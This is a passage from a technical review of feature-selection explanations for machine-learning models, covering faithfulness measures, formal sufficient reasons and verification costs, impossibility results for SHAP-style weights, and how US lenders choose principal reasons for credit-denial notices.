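The three answers lead to different advice on choosing a measure. Averaging the measures would be reasonable if they were noisy readings of one quantity. If the requirement is incomplete, an average of sufficiency and comprehensiveness mixes two claims that the user may not have wanted to make together. Shanklin and colleagues, who try to settle which claim applies to notices of credit denial, would have users publish their choice with the score. Sarpong and Commey reach a similar conclusion about weights and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind them.

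### How far the measures agree in practice

The tables in *ERASER* allow a rough check of how often sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict on real data. Excluding the random order, they cover three explainers on seven datasets, which gives 21 pairwise comparisons. In 16 of these, the same explainer is better on both measures. The other five are all between gradients and attention, where gradients have better comprehensiveness and attention has better sufficiency. In this small sample, the measures conflict only where the explainers' sufficiency is close, with differences of 0.009 to 0.015. However, these scores are averages over whole datasets, and they may hide many conflicts on the individual texts whose explanations users see.

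Faithfulness scores also transfer poorly between datasets. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, applied LIME, SHAP and one-at-a-time removal to 32 datasets, using two measures of faithfulness. They concluded that the quality of explanations seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features. If so, an explainer's good score on one company's loan data is weak evidence that it will do well on another's.

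Studies of how well these tests work have had mostly discouraging results. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and others applied reliability checks from psychology in 2020 and found that measures for saliency maps don't capture the same notion of fidelity. Miró-Nicolau and two co-authors judged in 2025 that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Azzolin and others concluded the same year that, for networks that work on graphs, faithfulness may not even be a sensible goal for designers, at least in some settings.

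When explainers such as SHAP and integrated gradients pick the same features, their agreement may be little evidence that they are right. Explainers also often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features inside a small language model, GPT-2 Small, rather than words in its input, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained a simple classifier to read the sentiment of film reviews from 116 of these internal features, and ranked the features by importance using SHAP and two gradient methods. They also intervened on each feature and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The three rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but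 they correlated with the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the three methods did detectably better than chance at predicting whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful".

Part of that gap may be due to the set-up, because the methods explained the added classifier while the interventions changed GPT-2. The two may not use the same features, so an explanation could be faithful to the classifier but useless for predicting GPT-2's behavior.

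Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the methods on known edits. They appended a clause expressing sentiment to neutral sentences and deleted the one sentiment word from others, then checked whether the methods ranked the internal features that had changed above those that hadn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The methods scored 0.792 for added clauses and 0.520 for deleted words, so they could usually locate a signal that was present but did little better than guessing when one had been removed.

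## What can be proved about a selection, and at what cost

Any test that removes features tries only some of the possible changes to an input, and an untried change might overturn the result. A proof can cover every possible change. Researchers usually try to prove that if we hold the selected features fixed, no change to the other features can alter the prediction. They call a set of features with this property a sufficient reason.

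Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a machine to reject papers. One of their sample explanations is that a paper has more than 10 pages and a font size below 11 points, which is sufficient for rejection whatever else the paper contains. The paper's author therefore knows that better content alone would not have prevented the rejection. The condition that Rudin's lender copied from its list is also a sufficient reason.

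### A guarantee over every completion

A completion of *S* is any input *z* that matches *x* on the features in *S* and has any values elsewhere. *S* is a sufficient reason for the prediction *f(x)* if

$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } z_S=x_S$$

A sufficient reason requires much more than a good sufficiency score, which depends on a single altered input. The toy sentiment program returns 0.7 for "nice" alone, so {nice} had a perfect sufficiency score on the first toy review. But {nice} isn't a sufficient reason for an output of exactly 0.7, because a text that contains both "nice" and "very good" gets 0.9. It does guarantee an output of at least 0.7.

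Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job (*a*) and savings (*b*), or who has a guarantor (*c*):

$$f=(a \text{ AND } b)\text{ OR } c$$

An applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor is the input (1,1,0). If we hold *a* and *b* at 1, the output is 1 whether *c* is 0 or 1, so {a, b} is a sufficient reason. We can't drop either feature, since (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) both lead to rejection.

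If the applicant also has a guarantor, the input is (1,1,1), and {a, b} and {c} each guarantee approval. One lender's program might look for a guarantor first and stop when it finds one, while another's checks the job and savings first. Both programs approve exactly the same people, so no proof about their outputs can show which features either of them used. A method that always returns the smallest sufficient reason would give {c} for both.

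Most methods for neural networks look for a set from which no feature can be dropped, which need not be the smallest. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the procedure, which starts with the whole input, frees one feature at a time, and keeps it free if the prediction is still guaranteed. The explanation depends on the order in which the method tries the features. On (1,1,1), if we try *a*, then *b*, then *c*, we can free *a* and *b*, which leaves {c}. If we start with *c*, we can free it but must then keep *a* and *b*, which leaves {a, b}.

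One remedy is to list all the minimal sufficient reasons. Barceló and colleagues cite work by João Marques-Silva and others that does this for linear and naive Bayes classifiers. But the list can be very long. If a model outputs yes whenever at least 15 of 30 binary features are on, then for an input with all 30 on, any 15 features form a minimal sufficient reason, which makes 155,117,520 reasons to list.

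*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations (2022)* calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of them. For (1,1,0), the guarantor feature, *c*, belongs to none, so it is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley weight is −0.21 if each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because lacking a guarantor lowers an applicant's chances when the other features are unknown. Someone who wants to know whether finding a guarantor would change this decision needs the relevancy test, which shows that it would not.

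### A billion completions

With 30 free binary features, there are 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, completions to rule out. A computer that checks a million completions per second would take about 18 minutes. With 60 free features, it would take more than 36,000 years.

Some models allow shortcuts. In a decision tree, we follow one branch wherever the tree tests a fixed feature and both branches wherever it tests a free one. If every leaf we reach has the same label, the set is sufficient. (This assumes that no path tests a feature twice.)

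For a linear model, we can check whether a selection of features is sufficient by considering only the worst case. Suppose four binary features have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the model outputs yes if the total is at least 5, and all four features are on. If we fix the first two, the worst case is that the other two are off, which leaves a total of 7, so the pair is sufficient. No single feature is sufficient, because the largest weight is 4. To find a smallest sufficient set, we add features from the largest weight down until the total reaches 5.

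Barceló and colleagues proved how hard these tasks are for models with binary features and a yes-or-no output. The table calls a task "easy" if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is a sufficient reason | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Find out whether one of a given size exists | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
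| Count the completions with a positive prediction | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Checking a set of features for such a network is hard because every known method takes exponential time on some networks. Finding a small set is harder still because, under standard assumptions, it would take exponentially many checks in the worst case, even if each check were instant.

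These results give some support to Rudin's preference for trees and linear models, although finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a tree. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that ease of computation is the right definition of interpretability. The results concern the worst case, and explaining a particular trained network may be much easier.

### Proofs for trained networks

A network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for a range of inputs without checking each one. It passes lower and upper bounds through the layers. Suppose a ReLU unit receives *p* − *q*, where *p* is fixed at 1 and *q* can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The difference is between 0.5 and 1, and so is the unit's output. If *q* could go up to 2, the difference might be positive or negative, and the verifier might have to consider the two cases separately. Twenty such units can require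 checking about a million combinations.

To keep the work manageable, researchers usually let each free feature change by at most a small amount ε. The proof then certifies stability, meaning that changes this small outside the selected set can't alter the prediction. It doesn't assume any distribution of inputs, but it covers only the chosen range. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε is 0.25, a black pixel can become dark grey but not white, so the proof doesn't cover erasing a black stroke from a handwritten digit.

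In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) computed explanations of this kind with a program called FaVeX. These are their averages for the 784-pixel MNIST digits.

| Network | ReLU units | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 50 units | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
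| Convolutional, 3 layers | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 248 | 45 minutes |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 452 | 4 hours |

The unit counts for the convolutional networks are for colour images. The averages cover 100 images for each of the two small networks, ten for the third and only three for the last. Since ε also changes, the growth in the number of pixels isn't due to network size alone. The largest network took about seven hours per colour photograph.

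De Palma and colleagues call an explanation with 452 pixels, or 58% of the image, "too large to be meaningful". Worse, none of those pixels had been shown to be necessary. The verifier ran out of time on each one, and the method keeps every pixel it can't prove unnecessary.

De Palma and colleagues therefore propose letting undecided pixels vary too and reporting them separately. For the largest network, this cut the time to 74 minutes and split the explanation into two groups. The first contains 207 pixels for which the verifier found an altered image with a different prediction once the pixel was free to vary, and the second contains the 249 that remained undecided. This split is more informative, but the two groups together are slightly larger than the original explanation.

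The choice of order also affects the size of explanations in practice. On traffic signs, explanations for the smallest network averaged 352 pixels with one order and 737 with another, though both came with the same guarantee.

Advocates value these proofs because heuristic explainers offer no guarantee. An unlucky sample can mislead LIME, for example, and such errors matter in medicine or transport. Advocates can also reasonably defend large explanations. If a network spreads its evidence over 400 pixels, a proven set of 400 is correct, and a heuristic's list of ten would wrongly suggest that the rest don't matter. But this defence requires knowing that the 400 pixels are needed, which the runs that timed out did not establish.

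Another approach is to restrict the network. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so a verifier can examine each feature alone. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports a method that finds smallest sufficient reasons for these models with a logarithmic number of verifier queries instead of an exponential one. However, such a model can't represent interactions between features.

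Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, 2026) add interactions back by letting each part of the sum depend on several features. They prove that the search then becomes as hard as for general networks, even if each part has a fixed limit on its number of features. The search becomes manageable again if the parts overlap only sparsely, or if the explanation must meet a stronger guarantee.

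The stronger guarantee lets each part of the sum choose its own values for the free features. Refaeli and colleagues illustrate it with two parts that share the feature *x*<sub>2</sub>, and a model that says yes if the total is at least 0. We hold the other features fixed:

| Value of *x*<sub>2</sub> | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The answer is yes either way, so the fixed features are a sufficient reason. But if the first part may use 0 while the second uses 1, the total is −4 and the stronger guarantee fails. Requiring the stronger guarantee lets the method analyse each part separately, but the explanation may include features it could have left out. On nine benchmarks, the explanations were still much smaller than those from the usual one-at-a-time procedure.

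None of these methods yet works on the models people most want explained. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* acknowledges that verification doesn't scale to state-of-the-art models. The largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested has 17 million parameters and was trained with a method designed to make networks easier to verify. They add that text may need substantially different techniques, because words don't change by small amounts.

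### Sufficient with high probability

A guarantee over every completion includes inputs that never occur, such as an 18-year-old with a 30-year credit history. A set may need extra features just to rule these out. The obvious relaxation is to ask that the prediction hold with probability at least δ:

$$\Pr\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr)\ge\delta$$

*On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) calls such a set δ-relevant. Setting δ to 1 gives back the ordinary sufficient reason.

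This probability depends on how the free features vary. For the applicant with a job, savings and a guarantor, suppose we fix only the job. If savings and guarantors are each present half the time, three of the four completions lead to approval, and the job is sufficient with probability 0.75. If only one applicant in a hundred has a guarantor, the probability drops to 0.505, even though the lender's rule is the same.

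Researchers often assume the simplest distribution. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), like earlier work, assumes that features are independent and uniformly distributed. That may be tolerable for a few unrelated columns, but in a photograph it would fill the unselected area with random static, which brings back the problem of out-of-distribution inputs.

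Estimating the probability for one given set takes little computation. If 10,000 random completions all give the same prediction, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of all completions give a different one. With 30 free binary features, there could still be about 320,000 exceptions.

Finding a small set is the hard part. Waeldchen, Macdonald and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021) that this is generally infeasible for Boolean circuits, which can be seen as special cases of neural networks. They also showed that allowing some slack around δ makes the problem easier, but that even then, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*<sup>1−α</sup> of the smallest, where *d* is the number of features and α is any positive number. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, the factor is about 4,000.

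Dropping features one at a time also stops being reliable, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. In the lending example, five of the eight possible applicants get approval, but only one of the four with *c* = 0 does. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) avoids this by modifying the criterion so that a set that meets it still does when features are added, and shows that minimal sets are then easy to find for decision trees.

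### Comparing explanations across real inputs

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid artificial completions by comparing real inputs with one another. Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that it contains a zebra. They define two properties:

- Consistency is the probability that another photograph with the same explanation gets the same label.
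- Sufficiency is the probability that another photograph containing a zebra gets the same label, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree.

Both probabilities depend on the inputs the model will receive in use. An explainer for an animal recogniser could safely ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia. Dasgupta and colleagues split an income dataset into two populations. Anchors, an explainer that gives simple rules, had the highest consistency in one, and SHAP had the highest in the other.

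To estimate either property, they collect a sample and count how often inputs that share an explanation also share a prediction. An explanation that applies to only one input in the sample counts as zero. They tried this on a linear model of film reviews with four ways of highlighting words:

| Explainer | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
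| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word of the review | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row is an artefact of the sample. Highlighting the whole review has a true consistency and sufficiency of 1, but each review is unique, so the sample contains no matching review to compare it with. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this problem can be unavoidable by constructing two explainers that, with probability 1, agree on any finite sample, even though one scores 1 on both properties and the other scores 0.5.

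The estimates work best when an explainer reuses a small number of explanations. To guarantee a mean squared error of at most ε, their bound calls for at least

$$n=\text{number of possible explanations}\times\frac{12}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

inputs. For a typical error of about 0.1, ε is 0.01, and the bound comes to roughly 6,800 inputs per possible explanation. Real cases can need far fewer. With a decision tree of 2,048 leaves that served as its own explanation, 4,300 inputs were enough to bring the estimate to 0.9, against a true value of 1.

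This approach never feeds the model a mangled input, which is an advantage over deleting words. But it can't distinguish between features that always occur together. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example of two equal numbers, an explanation that names the wrong one would have perfect consistency and sufficiency.

### Two models behind the same weights

A loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that she can't reliably work this out from the weights given by methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients.

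Two hypothetical models use only income, measured in units that put the applicant at 10. The first model's score is a tenth of her income. The second model's score rises by 0.25 per unit up to an income of 8, where it reaches 2, and then falls by 0.5 per unit. Both give 0 at an income of 0 and 1 at an income of 10. If the method compares her with someone who has no income, the weight must be 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. But a small raise improves her score under the first model and lowers it under the second.

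The theorem assumes that the method satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the weights add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's weight depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

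The model class must include models with any behaviour of interest near the applicant and piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks qualify. The feature must also vary continuously, and some of the baseline must lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood. The distribution can otherwise be anything.

Under these conditions, take any two ways the model might respond to a feature near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule that uses only the weights to decide between them. Then

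$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Here, sensitivity and specificity are the rule's lowest success rates over all models of each kind. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. The same limit applies to selecting the features with the largest weights, since the selection adds no information to the weights.

This result describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of their experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image experiments tested only single pixels, and one pixel rarely affects an image network's output much, so they are weaker evidence about the larger regions that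 people look for in a saliency map.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, showing that separate weights for each feature fail to represent even very simple functions when features are correlated. It proposes weighting groups of features instead.

The theorem leaves several things untouched. All the methods it discusses describe linear models correctly. Gradients correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small changes. Sufficient reasons aren't weights at all, and one that leaves out income does prove that no permitted change in income alone would alter the decision. (One that includes income doesn't prove the opposite, as the applicant with two sufficient reasons showed.)

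If a model's output can't change faster than a known rate, we can also test with high probability whether it responds to a feature by trying enough nearby inputs. Suppose that rate is 1, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature may move by 0.05. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random queries will detect such a response at least 92% of the time. For ten pixels that may change together, such as those of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

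## Reasons given for credit denials

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires a lender that rejects a loan applicant to state its "principal reasons" or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The document that lists these reasons, called an adverse action notice, is an everyday example of a feature-selection explanation.

### What the lender must disclose

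Regulation B puts the Act into effect, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender can choose how many reasons to give, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

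These rules put faithfulness ahead of plausibility. If a scoring system counted the age of an applicant's car against her, and this was a principal reason for the denial, the lender must tell her so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. Under Appendix C to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, lenders can use a checklist of common reasons, but ticking the closest one doesn't satisfy the rule if they actually used a different factor.

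The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can simply list "length of residence" and leave her to infer that she hadn't lived at her address long enough.

Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes behind the notices. One is to deter discrimination, since a lender that must explain its decisions will be less willing to reject people for reasons it can't admit. This works only if the notice is faithful, meaning that it names the factors the lender used. Otherwise a lender that had used race could cite a short credit history. The other is to show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve their finances or correct an error in their file. This requires knowing which changes would have led to a different decision.

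### The law since 2025

In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. In the first, it also reminded lenders to validate any method that explains a complex model by approximating it. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, point out that the CFPB didn't say how to do this validation.

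The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave general reasons, mainly that guidance should reduce the burden on companies and that the agency was cutting back enforcement. The notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

*CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes under a new rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The most relevant one here removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rules with a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group more than others. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the duty to send notices and the ban on deliberately treating people differently. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have the agency's specific guidance on algorithms.

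Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring, contributed to a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An American notice must list the principal reasons but need not mention an algorithm. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right was to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has since revised its timetable for high-risk systems, so the right may not have much practical effect until later.

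### Dividing the gap from an approved applicant

The official interpretation gives two examples of how a lender can select its reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants, and give the factors with the largest shortfalls as its reasons. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

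Both examples suit a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. When factors interact, a factor has no score of its own to compare. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a method for such models. They worked at Wells Fargo, an American bank that later applied for a patent on the procedure:

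1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Group closely related columns into factors.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors, using Shapley values.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The score is the logarithm of the odds of default, so a higher score means a riskier applicant. The procedure calculates each factor's share by switching the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, and averaging that factor's effect on the score over all possible switching orders.

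Nair and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers, with ten columns of data. A neural network declined anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeded 25%. One declined applicant had a predicted chance of 85.8%. Without grouping, the four largest shares were 31%, 29%, 26% and 17%. The third was for the age of her oldest account and the other three were for late payments, so a notice listing four reasons would have given nearly the same reason three times. After grouping, late payments had a share of 75.7% and credit age 30.2%, while the other factors had small negative shares or none.

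Grouping correlated columns also keeps the procedure from testing the network on some impossible applicants. If it switches the columns one at a time, it may create an applicant who owes overdue money but has no overdue accounts.

But a lender can't find a group's share by adding up the shares of its columns. The three late-payment columns add up to 76.8%, while the group's share is 75.7%, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that such sums are generally wrong. It also points out that a group may be too vague to serve as a reason. A large share for revolving credit, such as credit cards, could come from a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

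Nair and colleagues also constrained their network so that predicted risk could only rise with late payments and credit inquiries, and only fall with credit age. This is a sensible precaution when a notice needn't include the direction of an effect. An unconstrained network might penalise somebody for a long credit history, and she would naturally take "length of credit history" to mean that hers was too short. The constraint did not reduce accuracy here. On test data, the constrained network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, against 78.7% for an unconstrained one. That fits Rudin's view of structured data, though one simulated dataset is weak evidence.

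### A notice that names the wrong factor

Suppose the reference profile has a risk score of 0, and the lender denies anyone who scores above 1.5. High debt and a short credit history add 2.0, but only when they occur together. Several recent inquiries add 1.2. An applicant with all three problems scores 3.2.

Debt adds 2.0 if short history is already present and nothing otherwise. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so debt and short history each get a share of 1.0. Inquiries always add 1.2, so a notice with only one reason would list inquiries.

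| What changes in the file | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | Denied |
| Inquiries | 2.0 | Denied |
| Debt | 1.2 | Approved |
| Short history | 1.2 | Approved |

The notice points the applicant to her inquiries, the one problem whose removal won't help her. Inquiries never affect this lender's decisions. Without the combination of debt and short history, they raise the score only to 1.2, which is not enough for a denial. With that combination, the score is already high enough for a denial, even without inquiries.

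The arithmetic is correct, but it divides the score among the features, and the applicant asked about the denial. If we divide the decision instead, counting a denial as 1 and an approval as 0, debt and short credit history each get half and inquiries get nothing.

With only three factors, a lender could avoid the problem by listing them all. Real models have more, and Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which two reasons must be chosen from four factors. A short history and heavy use of available credit jointly add 4, delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Splitting the joint effect equally assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so the notice names delinquency and inquiries. If the credit-use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

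An alternative is to rank each factor by how much the score falls when we correct that factor alone. This works in both examples but fails when either of two problems is enough for a denial. Suppose the invented model instead added the full 2.0 for debt or short history, and no more for having both. Correcting either one alone would not lower the score, so this ranking would put inquiries first. But correcting inquiries would still leave a score of 2.0 and a denial. The applicant would have to correct both debt and short history.

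The Shapley shares in this second model are again 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The same shares therefore describe both a lender that would approve the applicant if she paid off her debt and one that would reject her even if she did.

### Which choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues assess the Wells Fargo procedure against the wording and purposes of the rules. They find good support for a reference close to the approval line, because a notice explains why the lender denied an application rather than approving it, the first official example uses applicants at or just above the pass mark, and applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying.

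The demonstration by Nair and colleagues used a much stronger reference, with a predicted default risk of 1.6%. Another of their declined applicants had a risk of 29.4%, just over the 25% limit. In log-odds, she scored −0.88, compared with −1.10 for the limit and −4.12 for the reference. She missed approval by only 0.22, but the procedure divided the full 3.24 gap between her and the reference, attributing 59.4% of it to credit age and 36.2% to inquiries. These shares mostly explain why she wasn't an excellent applicant, rather than why she was declined.

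The choice of reference can change the main reason even without interactions. Suppose each year of credit history lowers the score by 0.1 and each inquiry raises it by 0.3, and an applicant has three years of history and four inquiries:

| Reference profile | Share of credit history | Share of inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years, one inquiry | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 years, one inquiry | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Nair and colleagues discuss using the closest point on the approval line as the reference, but object that the line is itself an estimate and that a different reference for every applicant would be hard to explain. Using the average of applicants who barely passed would avoid the second objection. But the law doesn't require this, since the other official example uses the average of all applicants.

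Shanklin and colleagues find no comparable answer for joint effects. Splitting them avoids counting the same 2.0 twice, which is reasonable if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the score. But the official interpretation doesn't define the term that way, and notices don't report shares. The educational purpose of notices is a reason to list factors whose correction would help, although the second invented model showed that correcting factors one at a time isn't a reliable guide either. Shanklin and colleagues think a lender that uses Shapley shares still has to justify how splitting joint effects influences the ranking.

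Their analysis covers denials that a model makes alone. Many lenders add fixed rules or human review, which the official interpretation also addresses. If a bankruptcy leads to automatic denial, the notice must disclose the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, so even a perfect explanation of the model would not supply them.

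### Tests on 3,000 rejected applicants

Blattner and Spiess tested tools that produce reasons for credit denials. The project was run by FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre whose funders for this work included JPMorgan Chase. The researchers trained models on American credit-bureau records and sampled 3,000 credit-card applicants whose chance of default was above 10% according to one model. Five companies and the researchers used various tools to name four features behind each rejection.

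Nobody knew the right answers, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests. They looked for other people with similar values on the four named features and checked whether the model accepted them. If those features really explained the rejection, it should have rejected most of these look-alikes too. They also changed the four features, where possible in the applicant's favour, and counted how many applicants the model then approved. These are the averages for the complex models, most of which used hundreds of features:

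| How the tool chose four features | Look-alikes accepted (lower is better) | Approved after the changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

Whether a tool used the sign of SHAP values mattered a great deal. Two other tools ranked the values by size and ignored their sign, so they could list a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for rejecting her. The model accepted up to 24% of their look-alikes. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, which makes the comparison with SHAP somewhat unfair, but the model accepted 20% of the look-alikes for even the best LIME tool.

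Like the comparisons of real inputs by Dasgupta and colleagues, the first test can't separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. In the second test, which partly addresses this problem, changing the features with the largest positive SHAP values lowered the predicted risk more than changing their closest correlates did.

Even so, the four features from the best tool were enough to get only 15% of applicants approved. Some of the other applicants were far above the limit, and in a model with hundreds of features, any four can have only a small effect. The companies also tried to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the complex models, their proposals often failed unless they included many changes or impractically large ones.

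Blattner and Spiess don't regard this as an argument against complex models. In real life, features change together, so someone who pays off a credit card improves several at once. She might also take out a personal loan to do it, which would undo much of the benefit. Predicting the result requires knowing how the rest of her finances would change, which can't be learned from any explanation of the lender's model.

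Blattner and Spiess also couldn't study how lenders translate features into the standard phrases used in notices to applicants, partly because their data provider had masked the names of some features. Even if a tool selects the right four features, the applicant could still receive a misleading description of them.
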